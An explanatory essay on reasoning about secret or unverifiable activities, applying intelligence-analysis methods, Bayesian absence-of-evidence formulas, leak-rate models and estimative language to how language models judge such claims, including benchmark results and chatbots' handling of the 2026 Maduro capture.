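# How Language Models Should Reason and Speak About Secret or Unverifiable Activities

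## Hidden activities and the questions people ask about them

A hidden activity is one that those responsible would conceal if it were taking place. The standard example is a secret weapons programme, but sabotage by a foreign state and a safety defect that a company keeps from its customers also qualify. People now ask about such activities when they use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On most topics, a lack of public evidence suggests that there is little to find. Questions about hidden activities are harder because a lack of evidence might mean either that nothing is going on or that the concealment is working, and the two can look the same from outside.

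Intelligence services have long worked under this difficulty and have developed habits of reasoning and writing to cope with it. Whether those habits would help a language model depends partly on the kind of question the user asks, because "nobody outside knows" covers several different situations.

### Four kinds of claim

Sometimes a person who knows the truth is hiding it. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary for arms control, said that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. China called the allegations "entirely without basis", according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from JIIA, a Japanese foreign-policy institute. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez, two analysts at a Washington think tank, compared commercial images of one part of the test site from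 March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They found no significant change and concluded that the images neither supported nor disproved the charge. China could have used another part of the site, or set off the device in a large underground cavern, which muffles the shock.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors the test ban, detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, at the time in question. Its sensors can identify a nuclear explosion only if the yield is about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that, and the organization declined to assign them a cause based on those data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

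Somebody in China knows the answer, though probably not many people do. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a British inquiry into pre-war intelligence on Iraq, observed that few people who work in such programmes see beyond their immediate surroundings. Still, a document, a defector or a visit to the right tunnel could in principle reveal the answer.

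Other matters are officially secret but partly public because someone has talked. What American and Chinese officials have offered each other in private about their nuclear sites has become partly public in this way. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had been "quietly holding talks" with China about its arsenal, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October CNN, citing a source familiar with the matter, reported that China had first raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, presented the American side as the one pushing for visits. Both accounts can be true, since one government may have raised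 the idea and the other taken it up, but an outsider cannot tell from them what each side wanted. This coverage doesn't establish that the talks are formally classified, but outsiders are in the same position as they are with a partly leaked classified file, because they have only the real details that someone chose to release for their own reasons.

Spying can't answer some questions because nobody knows the answer. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the council that prepares joint estimates for the US intelligence agencies, called these mysteries, as opposed to secrets. The size of the warhead on a Soviet missile was a secret. Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, told a government commission that whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year was a mystery, because Yeltsin did not know either. The Committee of Privy Counsellors made the same distinction and described mysteries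 as "essentially unknowable". That seems too strong for Nye's own example. Nobody could know the answer in January 1996, but anybody could a year later (Yeltsin was still president), so a forecast could turn out right or wrong.

Claims that nobody can test, now or later, are even harder to assess. Gregory Treverton, who once managed the production of those same joint estimates, gave an example in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. If no major terrorist attack occurs, did prevention work, was the country lucky, or had officials overstated the threat? Answering this would require knowing what would have happened without the prevention. Investigators can test parts of the question, for instance by finding the papers of a group that abandoned a plot, but nobody, including would-be attackers, can determine how much each explanation contributed overall.

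Real questions often mix these kinds. Suppose something did happen at the Chinese site. Rodgers and Bermudez list four possible explanations: China was trying to make existing warheads safer, to design new ones, or to learn what another country's concealed test would look like, or a safety experiment accidentally released more energy than its designers expected. Which explanation is right is another secret, and if it was an accident, perhaps a puzzle for some of the insiders too. The answer also depends on a definition, because governments have never agreed on exactly what counts as a nuclear test. Chinese and American officials could in theory agree on every physical fact and still give different answers to "did China test?".

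Treverton makes a similar complaint about Iraq. US intelligence treated whether Saddam Hussein had weapons as a matter of missing facts. It might have done better to ask whether he had reasons to boast of weapons he did not have. A model that treats a whole question like this as one secret is liable to make the same mistake.

### What a language model has to go on

Developers train a model on text collected up to a cut-off date. The model keeps something closer to a compressed impression of that text than to a library, and it often cannot trace a statement to its source. Anything written after the cut-off is missing.

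In the Chinese case, moving a model's training cut-off by a few days can change the evidence available to it. If the training text ends on 10 February 2026, it could include DiNanno's accusation of 6 February and the monitoring body's first response, issued the same day, in which CTBTO (2026) reported no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. It could not include the second statement, of 17 February, which described two small seismic events, or the magnitude of about 2.75 that another US official made public the same day, which appears in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO's two statements are consistent, but someone who had read only the first could easily conclude that the instruments had recorded nothing. With a cut-off in 2025, the training text would also lack the accusation and would contain only the vaguer worries about the site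 that the US State Department has published since 2019.

Many models can also search the web during a conversation. This helps with the cut-off, but it also brings in pages written at different times that disagree. For example, Rodgers and Bermudez searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at the test site on the day, but the monitoring body later reported two in the region. A model's answer may depend on which of these pages the search returned.

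*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how models from four families settle such conflicts. In a simulated group conversation, four sources give numerical estimates, and the model has to produce a single figure. One source, the focal source, departs from the others to a varying degree, and between zero and three of the others side with it. The score is the distance from the others' average to the model's figure, divided by the distance from the others' average to the focal source's figure. If the others average 100 and the focal source says 200, an answer of 100 scores 0, 150 scores 0.5, and 200 scores 1. The experiment also varied how the focal source presented its estimate, whether it disclosed a conflict of interest, and whether it spoke with authority. Claims about hidden activities present a similar situation, because a confident tone is easy to adopt and conflicts of interest are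 common.

A public chatbot does not have access to secret government files. Rodgers and Bermudez acknowledge that US intelligence agencies can draw on many more sources about the Chinese site than outsiders can. Leaked documents that reach the web may end up in a model's training text, but the model can't check them against a government archive, just as it can't for any other web page.

How much clandestine sources matter varies with the question. Nye illustrated this with hypothetical figures, supposing that they might supply 90 percent of the solution to a problem about North Korea but only 10 percent for one about the environment or AIDS. Even without measurements, it seems right that a model limited to open text is at a serious disadvantage on secrets and a much smaller one on mysteries, which people with security clearances cannot answer either.

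### What intelligence analysts do

Governments turn to secret sources when open ones are inadequate, and analysts make the results usable. The Committee of Privy Counsellors divides this work in Britain into stages. Collectors first obtain material through agents, intercepted signals or photographs. The next stage, validation, is to check whether the informant really said what was reported, whether he could have known it, and whether someone might be paying or deceiving him. Analysts then piece together the surviving fragments, and assessment puts the result into context for decision-makers. In the United States, the ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies, limits analysts to informing decisions rather than recommending policy.

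They do have to commit themselves. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, tells them not to dodge difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Three practices help them to do this without claiming more than they know:

- Estimative language: standard words such as "likely", each tied to a range of probability.
- Separate ratings for a source and its report. In the version that *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) turns into formal logic, the source receives a letter from A to F for reliability and the message a number from 1 to 6 for credibility.
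- Structured comparison of rival explanations, of which the best-known form is the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure associated with the CIA veteran Richards Heuer.

Practices designed for intelligence analysts, who can draw on agents and satellites, may not carry over to a chatbot. An analyst who notices a gap in the evidence can ask collectors to try to fill it, and is expected to under ODNI's standards. A chatbot can run another search, ask the user, or acknowledge the gap.

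### Prior probability, likelihood ratio and calibration

All three practices involve degrees of belief, so discussing them requires some terms from probability. The numbers are usually judgments, not measured frequencies. US guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) states that analysts' judgments do not come from statistical analysis unless the analysts say otherwise.

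The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before a given piece of evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio of that evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, which Smithsonian magazine describes as a technique for adjusting subjective probabilities in the light of new but inconclusive evidence, connects the two:

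new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Treverton gives doctors as an example of people who reason roughly this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient has a 10% chance of having some disease, based on medical history alone. A test comes back positive in 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 80 ÷ 20, or 4. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%.

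Counting patients gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 900 healthy patients, 180 also test positive. So 80 of the 260 patients who test positive have the disease, which is again about 31%. The test is good evidence and triples the probability of disease, but a patient who tests positive is still probably healthy. This often surprises people, and it applies equally to a defector's story. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not a claim is true has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind, however dramatic it looks.

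Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated analyst gives a probability of 30% to each of a hundred claims, about thirty of them should be true. Judging calibration requires multiple claims that are eventually confirmed or refuted, and many claims about hidden activities never are.

### The case of the guarded plant

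In a fictional case, a government runs a guarded plant and says it makes vaccines there. A group of exiles says the plant makes weapons, citing one defector. A newspaper repeats the group's report, and the government denies it. Satellite images show fences around the site, and inspectors who visited once found nothing. A user asks a language model whether the plant is making weapons.

The elements of this example are common. The Committee of Privy Counsellors notes that the technology for producing biological agents seldom differs from that of normal civilian industry, so the vaccine story is plausible and finding the equipment would not by itself refute it. British intelligence officers told the same inquiry that their service had been "viscerally wary" of exile organisations for half a century. Exiles may know a country well and also want its government gone. The defector's account has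 passed through at least two intermediaries before a reader sees it in the newspaper.

The inquiry gives an example similar to the fences. An informant reports that a factory has started up, and photographs show trucks moving around it. The photographs may confirm the report, or both may be based on the same activity outside the building. Likewise, a satellite and a passerby can both see a fence without seeing what goes on inside.

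"Weapons work" here means work on weapons at the plant, whether or not the plant also makes vaccines. Equipment that the government could one day use for weapons does not count. The inquiry's glossary likewise distinguishes a programme, which has people and resources assigned to it, from a capability. The plant's managers know which of the two they have, so this claim is of the same kind as the one about the Chinese test.

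The prior probability of weapons work, before considering the exiles' report, the newspaper story, the denial, the images or the inspection, is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. This figure is an assumption. A reader who thinks that governments of this sort are usually hiding something might start at 50%, and would then reach a higher final probability from the same evidence.

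## When missing evidence counts against a claim

Inspectors visited the guarded plant once and found nothing. This should lower the 20% probability of weapons work by an amount that depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the inspectors would have found such work if it had been there.

### The missing-evidence formula

Call the prior probability p and the detection probability d, and assume for now that the inspectors never raise a false alarm, so an innocent plant always gets a clean report. A clean report can come about in two ways. Either the plant is doing weapons work and the inspectors missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the plant is innocent, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of weapons work after a clean report is therefore:

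p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Of 1,000 plants like this one, 200 are doing weapons work. If d is 0.5, the inspectors catch 100 of those and give clean reports to the other 100, as well as to all 800 innocent plants. So 100 of the 900 clean reports, or about 11%, come from weapons plants.

| Detection probability | Probability of weapons work after a clean inspection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
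| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 5% |

The 0.5 in the case of the guarded plant is an assumption, as is the 20%. A reader who started at 50% would end at 33%. A second clean inspection of the same quality would lower the 11% to about 6%, but only if the two inspections could fail independently. If a false wall fooled the first team, it will probably fool the second.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a slogan people often use against this kind of reasoning, can't be literally true. He argues that a charitable reader should take it to mean that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence. This fits the table, where finding nothing in an inspection with a detection probability of 0.1 lowers the claim's probability by less than two percentage points. Few dead animals become fossils, for example, so a gap in the fossil record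 is only weak evidence that an animal never lived.

The slogan also works as a warning about d. Nobody measured the 0.5, and anyone who dislikes the answer can argue for a different value. Still, it is better to argue about d than about whether the clean report "means anything", because people can discuss d using facts, such as which buildings the inspectors entered, how much notice they gave, and whether weapons work leaves residues that are hard to scrub away. The report's date also matters, because a clean report from five years ago is no evidence about work that began last year.

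### Why silence does not prove good concealment

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from a clean report. Their argument goes like this:

1. If the government were making weapons at the plant, it would hide the work.
2. A government that hid the work competently would leave nothing for outsiders to find.
3. Outsiders have found nothing.
4. So the government is making weapons and hiding them competently.

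Versions of this argument circulated about Iraq before the 2003 war, when inspectors kept coming back with little.

The three premises may all be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the government is so skilled that an inspection would miss weapons work 95% of the time. Inspectors would always find nothing at an innocent plant, so the likelihood ratio of a clean report is 0.95, and the probability of weapons work falls from 20% to about 19%. With perfect concealment it stays at 20%, and no level of concealment makes it rise. A clean report is indeed only weak evidence against weapons work when the government is skilled at hiding it, but the argument mistakes that weak evidence against the claim for evidence in its favour.

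An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, gives the general principle that a prior probability is the average of the probabilities that would follow from each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Before the visit to the plant, with d at 0.5, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors find weapons work, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that they find nothing, which would lower it to 11.1%. The weighted average is 20%, the same as the prior. Anyone who thinks that a discovery would have raised the probability must therefore accept that finding nothing lowers it, at least slightly.

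Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, remarked that conspiracy theories were the only theories he knew of whose believers treat evidence against them as evidence for them. He had some sympathy for this reasoning. Neutrinos are hard to detect, he pointed out, but they don't try to avoid detection, whereas Richard Nixon tried to divert the Watergate investigation. An investigator who dropped every suspicion that the evidence failed to support would have stopped suspecting Nixon too early. Keeley therefore rejected the usual complaint that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable.

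He even wrote that in such cases a lack of evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" the theory. That concedes too much, because active concealment explains why evidence is missing, which raises the likelihood ratio of that absence towards 1 but can't raise it above 1.

Keeley himself objected to what believers have to assume as time passes. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, some people held that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had known of the plot and covered up its failure to stop it. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers had to assume that the FBI was part of the cover-up. Reporters didn't expose it, so believers had to assume that some of them were part of it too. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) observes that a believer can always rescue the theory by assuming there are more conspirators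 or that they are smarter.

The formula shows how much probability a claim loses even when someone can explain away the missing evidence. Suppose an honest inspection would certainly have found weapons work at the plant, and a government doing such work had a 5% chance of successfully bribing the inspectors. Someone who believes the exiles can say that the government bribed the inspectors, and nothing in the clean report contradicts this. The claim is still possible, so the believer may feel that it has survived a test. With a detection probability of 0.95, however, the clean report lowers the probability of weapons work from 20% to about 1%.

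### When silence is itself unusual

In one kind of case silence really does raise the probability of a hidden activity. To see when, drop the assumption that an innocent situation never produces a finding. Let f be the chance that a search turns something up when there is no hidden activity. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is then:

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

This is greater than 1 only if f is larger than d, so the missing evidence must be something we would expect to see more often if nobody were hiding anything.

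Georgy Flyorov noticed a silence of this sort in 1942. He was a young Soviet physicist who, with Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. While serving in the air force, he looked through American and British physics journals in a university library for responses to the discovery and found none. He also noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, although it had been one of the busiest subjects in physics two years earlier, and that well-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. Flyorov correctly concluded that the Americans had made the research secret because they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. American physicists had begun withholding their fission papers in 1940, and the bomb project was under way.

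An example with invented numbers shows why this inference differs from the one about the plant. Suppose the papers had a 60% chance of disappearing if there was a secret bomb project and a 10% chance if there was not. The likelihood ratio of the silence is then 6, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to 60%. But war might have emptied the journals anyway by moving physicists to radar and other urgent work. If that raises the chance of silence without a bomb project from 10% to 30%, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability reaches only 33%. The more that other branches of physics had kept publishing as before, the stronger Flyorov's case would have been.

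He had a record of how much public information to expect, which people who cite silence as proof of concealment usually lack. An outsider could look for a similar baseline for the guarded plant. A working vaccine factory normally leaves public traces, such as licences, sales and orders for supplies. If the plant has supposedly made vaccines for ten years and nobody has ever bought one, the government's story becomes less likely and weapons work becomes more likely, but only somewhat, because a vaccine plant that failed or never opened would have nothing to sell either.

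### How often secrets leak

A secret can come out through a search or because someone who knows it talks. The longer nobody talks, the more that silence should count against the claim. "Somebody would have talked" is probably the most common argument against allegations of secret plots.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on it. Let N be the number of people who know the secret and r the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose. (Grimes uses the letter p for this rate.) The chance L that the secret has leaked after t years is:

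L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The term (1 − r)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks the secret. The exponential then accumulates this yearly risk over time. It assumes that leaks are independent and that a secret kept for twenty years is as likely to leak in the next year as a new one.

Grimes estimated r from three secrets that came out: the internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the time it did.

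| Secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated r per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately used high figures for the number of people, such as the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. This makes each person look more discreet, which favours the conspirators. He then used the lowest leak rate, about four in a million. He assumed that 411,000 people would have had to know about a faked moon landing, according to Grist's *Most conspiracy theories have one giant problem*. His formula gives that secret a 56% chance of leaking in the first year and a 98% chance within five.

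The formula is much less decisive for smaller secrets. At a plant like the guarded one, but with no defector, 300 people might have known about weapons work for ten years. The chance of a leak by now would be about 1% at the rate of four in a million, and about 51% at the FBI rate, which is roughly the detection probability of the inspection. Ten years of silence would therefore leave the 20% almost unchanged or nearly halve it, depending on which of the three exposed secrets supplies the rate. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable, but at his lowest rate a thousand people have only about a 4% chance of a leak in ten years.

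Critics found a mathematical error almost at once. The original paper calculated the risk for a group that shrinks as its members die by multiplying the current year's risk by the whole time elapsed. In one example with 5,000 people, the chance that the secret had already leaked rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, although that chance cannot fall over time. The error does not affect groups of constant size. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) within five weeks that summed the risk over time instead, and his later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same method. One reader also called Grimes's input values "completely unsupportable" in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016).

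The inputs are a more serious problem. All three secrets in the table came out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022), building on the philosopher David Coady, points out that nobody can list the secrets that are still safe, so nobody can work out what share of all secrets leak. Choosing only exposed secrets probably makes leaks look too common, while overstating the number of people involved makes them look too rare. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

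Little Atoms asks why a conspirator's death should end the risk of exposure, since people do find papers in attics, and how anyone decides that a leak has happened. Hagen takes up the second question with the case of Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed, but the government dismissed the story. Hagen argues that a confession may do little to settle an allegation, because outsiders can't tell whether to believe it. He doesn't offer the case as proof of a plot. A defector has also talked about the guarded plant, and the dispute is over whether the story is true.

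Hagen concludes that people should judge each theory on its own evidence. That seems right for a programme with a few hundred trained and closely watched staff, most of whom know only their own part of it. But it seems too lenient for a theory that needs hundreds of thousands of people to keep quiet for decades, because with that many people, even a very low leak rate makes the absence of leaks evidence against the theory.

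### Whether language models can tell a gap from a "no"

A model that searches for records of weapons work at the plant and finds none has to decide how strongly the lack of records counts as evidence that no such work took place. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version of this decision. In one example, the model is asked whether any paper at a certain conference had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and is shown a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is "no". If it contains only the top twenty results of a keyword search, the right answer is "unknown". The answer is also "unknown" if the list is complete for the main track but leaves out the others, because the question covers every track.

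The main test has 5,000 invented examples in 2,500 pairs. The two examples in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how much the evidence covers. This is a good design because a model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets exactly half of the examples right. A second set of 1,599 examples uses real conference proceedings and drug labels.

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models. The table shows how often each model gave an unjustified "no" and how often it got both members of a pair right, first with a plain prompt and then with a prompt that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

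| Model | Unjustified "no", plain prompt | Unjustified "no", rule and reasoning | Both right, plain prompt | Both right, rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 28% | 43% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 25% | 23% | 71% |

The better prompt helped a good deal, but not when only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete, which is where the models most needed help. They recognised this in at most 28% of cases under any of the four main prompts. Asking Qwen to check its answer cut its unjustified "no" answers to 9%, but also made it overcautious, so that it answered "unknown" to 42% of the questions where "no" was correct. Haiku also struggled with incomplete lists in the real documents. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, it answered correctly for only 28% of the incomplete proceedings lists, compared with 98%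 of those that were complete but too narrow.

Larger models may well do better. But these three did worst when given a few search results that weren't labeled as incomplete, and most of what a model finds about a hidden activity is of that kind. The test also allows only two answers. It treats a complete record as having a detection probability of 1 and counts everything else as "unknown". By that standard, almost every question about a hidden activity is "unknown", including the one about the plant, even though the clean inspection lowered the probability from 20% to 11%.

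A reader can use silence as Flyorov did only after noticing that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could do this. Each model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and had to list what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The F1 score rewards a model for finding missing items and penalises it for listing items that are still there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

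The models spotted added text far more easily than deleted text. Three of them scored about 99.5% at spotting foreign lines inserted into poems, but between 30% and 74% at spotting deleted lines. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which links each piece of text to other pieces, because a deleted line leaves nothing to link to. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

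These are 2025 models, and newer ones have probably improved. But Fu and colleagues gave them the complete original for comparison. No one has the full set of papers that physicists would have published without a bomb project, so a model would have to estimate it from earlier years, as Flyorov did.

### Events after the training cut-off

Checking a model's memory is also a kind of search. For events after the training text ends, the detection probability d is zero, so the formula leaves the prior unchanged. A model's failure to recall such an event is therefore no evidence about whether it happened. Coverage of the months just before the cut-off is also likely to be thin, because much of what people write about an event appears later.

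The model may also lack reliable information about when its knowledge ends. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers state cut-off dates as a guide for users, not a guarantee. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and some developers give no date.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had done it, and published the replies in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. Perplexity, an AI search service, said credible reporting did not support the premise. Google's Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude first said it had no information about such an event as of its January 2025 cut-off, then searched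 the web and summarised the news correctly.

WIRED called the errors expected behaviour, since the ChatGPT model's training data ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. The developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they blame the system that decides when to search. The improvement does not seem to have been uniform, because in a test that Republic World (2026) published the same day, ChatGPT found reports of the capture but still presented them as speculative. Perplexity failed for a different reason, which a spokesman explained to WIRED. Its system had classed the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model.

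CJR convincingly explains why ChatGPT failed to search, but even without searching, ChatGPT didn't have to deny the event. Claude began with a similar gap in its knowledge and limited its statement to the period before its cut-off. ChatGPT treated the gap as evidence that the event hadn't happened, then attributed the question to confusion caused by sensational headlines and misinformation. This resembles the argument from good concealment, because a report that contradicts the model's belief becomes another example of misinformation. The question itself was also evidence of the capture, since people do ask trick questions but are much more likely to ask why a president has been captured if it has happened.

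The more likely a search is to find evidence of an event, the more an empty result counts against it. A news search made hours after a public raid on a capital city would almost certainly find reports of it, so an empty result would be strong evidence that no raid had happened. If weapons work were taking place inside the guarded plant, one more news search might have a 5% chance of detecting it, so an empty result would lower the probability of such work only from 11.1% to 10.6%.

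## Putting a likelihood into words

After one clean inspection, the probability of weapons work at the guarded plant is about 11%. A language model will often express this figure with a word such as "unlikely" or "possible", which the user could take to mean 2% or 40%. American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, and their successors still disagree about whether to solve it with better words or plain numbers.

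### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. They wrote that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that oversaw such estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had thought an attack much less likely.

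Kent then asked the other members of the board what they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20% and the highest about 80%.

The second discovery seems worse than the first, because a reader puzzled by a phrase can ask about it, as this one did, while the board members thought they already agreed. They had worked over the text together, yet some believed an attack was likely and others believed it was not. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier agreements had been real.

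Another loose phrase reached a president ten years later, when the CIA was planning to land a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to bring down Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". They chose these words over "a three-out-of-ten chance", according to *Confronting the Fog of War*, Hamilton College's report of a talk by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) recounts that senior officials kept citing the judgment during the weeks of debate before the landing, which failed within days.

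*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes Peter Wyden on a General Gray, who in 1977 was still "severely troubled" that he had not insisted on figures. Gray thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the project's key misunderstandings. People who took part in a disaster have some reason to blame a word for it, so this is not the best evidence of how officials read the word in 1961.

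The memorandum was also confusing in a way that a percentage alone would not have fixed. Just before the phrase "fair chance", the Joint Chiefs gave "a favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success. They added that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken the favourable view of the landing for a favourable view of the whole plan. An answer about the guarded plant could similarly confuse the ability to make weapons with actual work on them.

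### Kent's table and his opponents

Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to settle the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then gave this up because the distinctions were sharper than the evidence could justify. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps:

- Almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points.
- Probable: 75%, give or take about 12.
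- Chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10.
- Probably not: 30%, give or take about 10.
- Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5.

They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Kent wrote that it is possible for any horse in a race to win, even one with three legs. He therefore banned phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", which imply odds without giving them. By his rule, a model that puts the chance of weapons work at the plant at 11% shouldn't call it "possible", because the word would be equally true at 1% and at 90%.

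Kent also disliked "apparently", "suggests" and above all "reportedly", which let a writer pass on a claim without saying how far to believe it. "The plant reportedly makes weapons" is accurate, because the exiles did report it. Chatbots often use this kind of wording, which sounds careful but doesn't tell the reader how likely the claim is.

Combined phrases raise a smaller problem. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, then "we believe it is likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which nobody intends. Kent would have ruled that "likely" expresses the odds and "we believe" merely softens the tone.

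Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought that such definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent admitted the force of their other argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully defined meaning however hard the writer tries to convey it. He gave up on printing his table at the back of every estimate and resorted to nagging his colleagues.

One of those colleagues, Wark, checked how far people already agreed on what such expressions meant. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), he collected questionnaires from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials, who chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. He counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70% of answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common answer.

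| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Analysts within ten points | Most common answer, officials | Officials within ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

The results partly support both camps. People shared a rough meaning for "probably" and "unlikely" without anyone imposing it, so the poets were too pessimistic about communication. But thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate, analysts still had no common meaning for "serious possibility", and their answers clustered around two different values. Wark acknowledged that people who objected to the exercise had probably thrown the questionnaire away.

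### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further and tried using numbers. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in May 1976, thought analysts could use percentages if weather forecasters could. Marchio (2014) describes this in *If the Weatherman Can*, using declassified memoranda and an interview with Wilson.

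From January 1976 the agency put percentages into selected reports to show how probable a judgment was, and a letter, A, B or C, to show the analyst's confidence in the source material. At the end of the trial it asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages, which they thought made the reports and the briefings based on them more credible. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving a percentage for every major judgment in its short notices on current events.

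With a reply rate of 17%, the results could be heavily biased, since readers who liked the experiment may have been more inclined to answer. The survey also measured satisfaction rather than whether readers understood the judgments better. Using a percentage to make a report more credible is an improvement only if the report deserves to be believed.

The practice continued at least until August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but its most powerful supporters had left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. A study that year, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, reported that the numerical scales had not "struck any very responsive chord with users". Readers seemed content with "probably" and "likely", even though, according to the study, these words did not mean the same to everyone.

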